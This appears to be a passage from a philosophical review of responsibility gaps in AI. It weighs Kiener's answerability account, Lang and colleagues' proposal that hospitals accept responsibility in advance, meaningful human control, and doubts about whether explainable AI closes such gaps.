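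With AI, many people are in the driver's position. Kiener imagines a self-driving vehicle whose software, designed by Carol, speeds up on clear roads and occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. On a foggy day the vehicle speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both had a duty to guard against accidents. Testers, regulators and interface designers may be answerable too. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, where each person's slice gets smaller as more people share it.

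These people can be answerable for the crash without understanding the system's output, but an explanation may still be necessary to find out who they are. In another of Kiener's cases, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the vehicle speed up. Without that glitch, a malfunction in Carol's backup software would have done the same. Only Dan is answerable, because the backup never operated. The victim's family can't tell this case from one in which both faults operated unless somebody reconstructs what happened inside the vehicle.

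On this view, Herbert, the developers and the company may all owe April an answer, but if they were all careful, she has nobody to resent. Kiener leaves the question of blame open until an inquiry finds a fault, and asks why anyone would need blame if society had a fair practice of holding people answerable. One reason, given by Baum and colleagues, is that managers who expect blame decide more carefully. Kiener thinks having to answer also encourages care. This is plausible for a manager who will have to face April in person, but less so for one of several hundred engineers.

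Kiener admits that these numbers create a dilemma. Nobody can hold hundreds of people answerable in practice, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for some of them to volunteer to be answerable.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Lang and colleagues work out such an arrangement for hospitals. Their main example is a radiologist who trusts the system and skips a biopsy. They identify four duties that may become impossible to fulfil when the system is opaque, and ask different groups to take responsibility for them.

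| Duty | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| Anticipating when and for whom the system will fail | Developers and their companies |
| Explaining to patients how the system reached its result | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Making up for harm afterwards | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Preventing the same error from happening again | Developers and their companies |

In their view, nobody is to blame for the errors that fall into these gaps, but it would still be wrong to refuse responsibility for them. They use Shlomo Cohen's term "forced supererogation" for a situation in which refusing to do something especially praiseworthy is wrong but not blameworthy. Refusing is wrong here because everyone knowingly chose the ignorance. A hospital gives up some insight into its diagnoses if it adopts an opaque system, and keeps the errors and biases of its doctors if it rejects one. Either way, it knows that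 some mistakes will follow.

The radiologist might complain that she lets her patient down if she ignores a system that is better than she is, and has to answer for its mistakes if she follows it. Lang and colleagues reply that some situations are this harsh, and that sharing the responsibility lightens each person's burden. This will not satisfy a junior doctor who had no say in buying the system. If the hospital can simply have her sign a declaration, it has created a moral crumple zone with her consent.

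People who accept a duty can fairly be blamed if they later neglect it. If a developer promises to investigate every reported error and leaves the reports unread, it is to blame when the same error recurs. But making a promise doesn't give the radiologist knowledge she lacks. Suppose she declares in January that she will answer for the system's mistakes. When it misreads a tumour in June, she knows no more about that tumour than a colleague who made no declaration. If ignorance excuses the colleague, it excuses her too. The patient's family may fairly resent her if she refuses to see them, but not for the misreading.

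*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes Mason's view that people can become responsible for biases they do not fully control by voluntarily taking responsibility for them. Mason limits this to actions that are genuinely the person's own, and it is doubtful whether a machine's misreading qualifies.

Kiener had earlier argued that suitably placed people could make themselves responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons simply by declaring it. Kiener now says the strongest objection is that nobody can create responsibility where none existed. But a declaration doesn't have to create responsibility if many people are already answerable. It gives others permission to hold the speaker answerable, so they do her no injustice by singling her out. This is a good solution to the dilemma about numbers, but it does not make anyone blameworthy who wasn't before.

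Clinicians are also supposed to accept responsibility for explaining how the system reached its result, although Lang and colleagues are writing about systems that nobody can explain. In the apology they draft, the radiologist tells the patient why she trusted the system, but not why it failed. Developers can retrain a system on its past mistakes, but will struggle to prevent a particular error from recurring if they do not know what caused it. Although both groups can accept these responsibilities without an explanation, explanation techniques could help them do what they have promised.

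### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a more demanding approach, in which people have to design a system so that someone can be responsible for it. The idea of "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics doubted that a human's mere presence was enough. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains the two conditions of their theory:

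- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

Both conditions are based on Fischer and Ravizza's work, which Matthias also used to argue that there is a gap. The "system" includes the people, institutions and rules around the machine. An automated car satisfies tracking, for example, if it gets a passenger home in time for a football match without taking corners dangerously fast or ignoring stop signs. To satisfy tracing, Uber would have had to train the safety driver in Tempe for her role and make it technically possible for her to carry it out, not just name her as the responsible person.

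Kozlovski argues that tracking is harder than it looks, because reasons often do not single out a best option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal in value either. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks people can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it.

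A hiring system could face a similar choice between two very different managers and still have to rank one above the other. If Herbert follows the ranking, he may never realise that the reasons did not favour either candidate and that he could have decided for himself what kind of manager the company should have. A reason explanation that made this clear would help him more than a confident recommendation.

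By design, the theory does not specify how much a person has to understand to satisfy tracing. Knowing how a system usually behaves might be enough in some settings, while others might require expert knowledge of its inner workings. Santoni de Sio wrote in 2024 that explainability is an interesting part of a strategy against responsibility gaps, but "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for dealing with them. Kozlovski replies that when a system advises people, avoiding a gap often depends on their having access to its reasons. Without those reasons, Herbert only passes on the system's advice, and can explain why he trusted the system but not why April was turned down.

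These positions are compatible, since an explanation can be unnecessary in general and still be the only practical option in a particular office. Knowing how the software usually behaves could have been enough for the safety driver in Tempe, but Herbert can't work out from such knowledge which consideration counted against April. He could change one entry in her application and run it again, but he would be producing a simple counterfactual explanation himself. Kozlovski is therefore right about Herbert, though Santoni de Sio is right that the point does not hold for every system.

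### Doubts about the gap itself

Oimann and Tollon suspect that the debate about responsibility gaps is "old wine in new bottles". They trace the debate to a disagreement over whether people hold someone responsible because she is responsible, or whether she is responsible because people hold her responsible. Many philosophers find the second view in P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which made attitudes such as resentment central to the study of responsibility.

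Robert Sparrow, who wrote an influential paper on killer robots, starts from capacities such as control and finds a responsibility gap. Himmelreich also starts from control, but finds that the commander has enough. Tigard and Coeckelbergh start from how people hold one another responsible, and expect those practices to adapt to AI. Oimann and Tollon found no author who starts from practices and believes the gap exists.

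If practices alone settled who is responsible, an explanation would matter only as far as it changed whom people blame. But then people could make small children responsible just by blaming them. Robots might be responsible too, since experiments show that people are inclined to blame them. Defenders of the view usually add that blame must be fitting. But then what Herbert knew about the recommendation matters again, because it affects whether it is fitting to blame him.

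Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether responsibility gaps exist, but they deny that "glass-boxing" a system, which makes every link between cause and effect visible, would close them. In a true gap, nobody is responsible, so an investigator who knew every cause would still find no culprit. This is right about explanations given after the harm, but an explanation that Herbert reads before he decides can still make him responsible for discrimination.

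Gogoshin accepts that AI leads to responsibility gaps but denies that they are unique to AI or that AI is their real cause. Gogoshin thinks the practice of blaming people was already seriously flawed, and that the benefits people hope to get from it, such as more responsible behaviour, do not depend on anyone deserving blame. The obvious objection is that a manager who knowingly discriminated against April seems to deserve her anger, whether or not it does any good. If Gogoshin is right, however, there is no deserved blame for XAI to restore, and XAI can be useful only for preventing harm.

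London's argument also makes XAI irrelevant to responsibility, but only if the patients harmed by a reliable system are merely unlucky. In Kiener's view, explanations don't affect whether anyone is answerable, but they help to find out who is. The remaining proposals make XAI less central without making it irrelevant. Himmelreich's commander and the employees who assess insurance claims without AI can be responsible without XAI. But a developer who has promised to prevent an error from recurring may need an explanation to keep that promise, and Herbert needs one before he decides about April.
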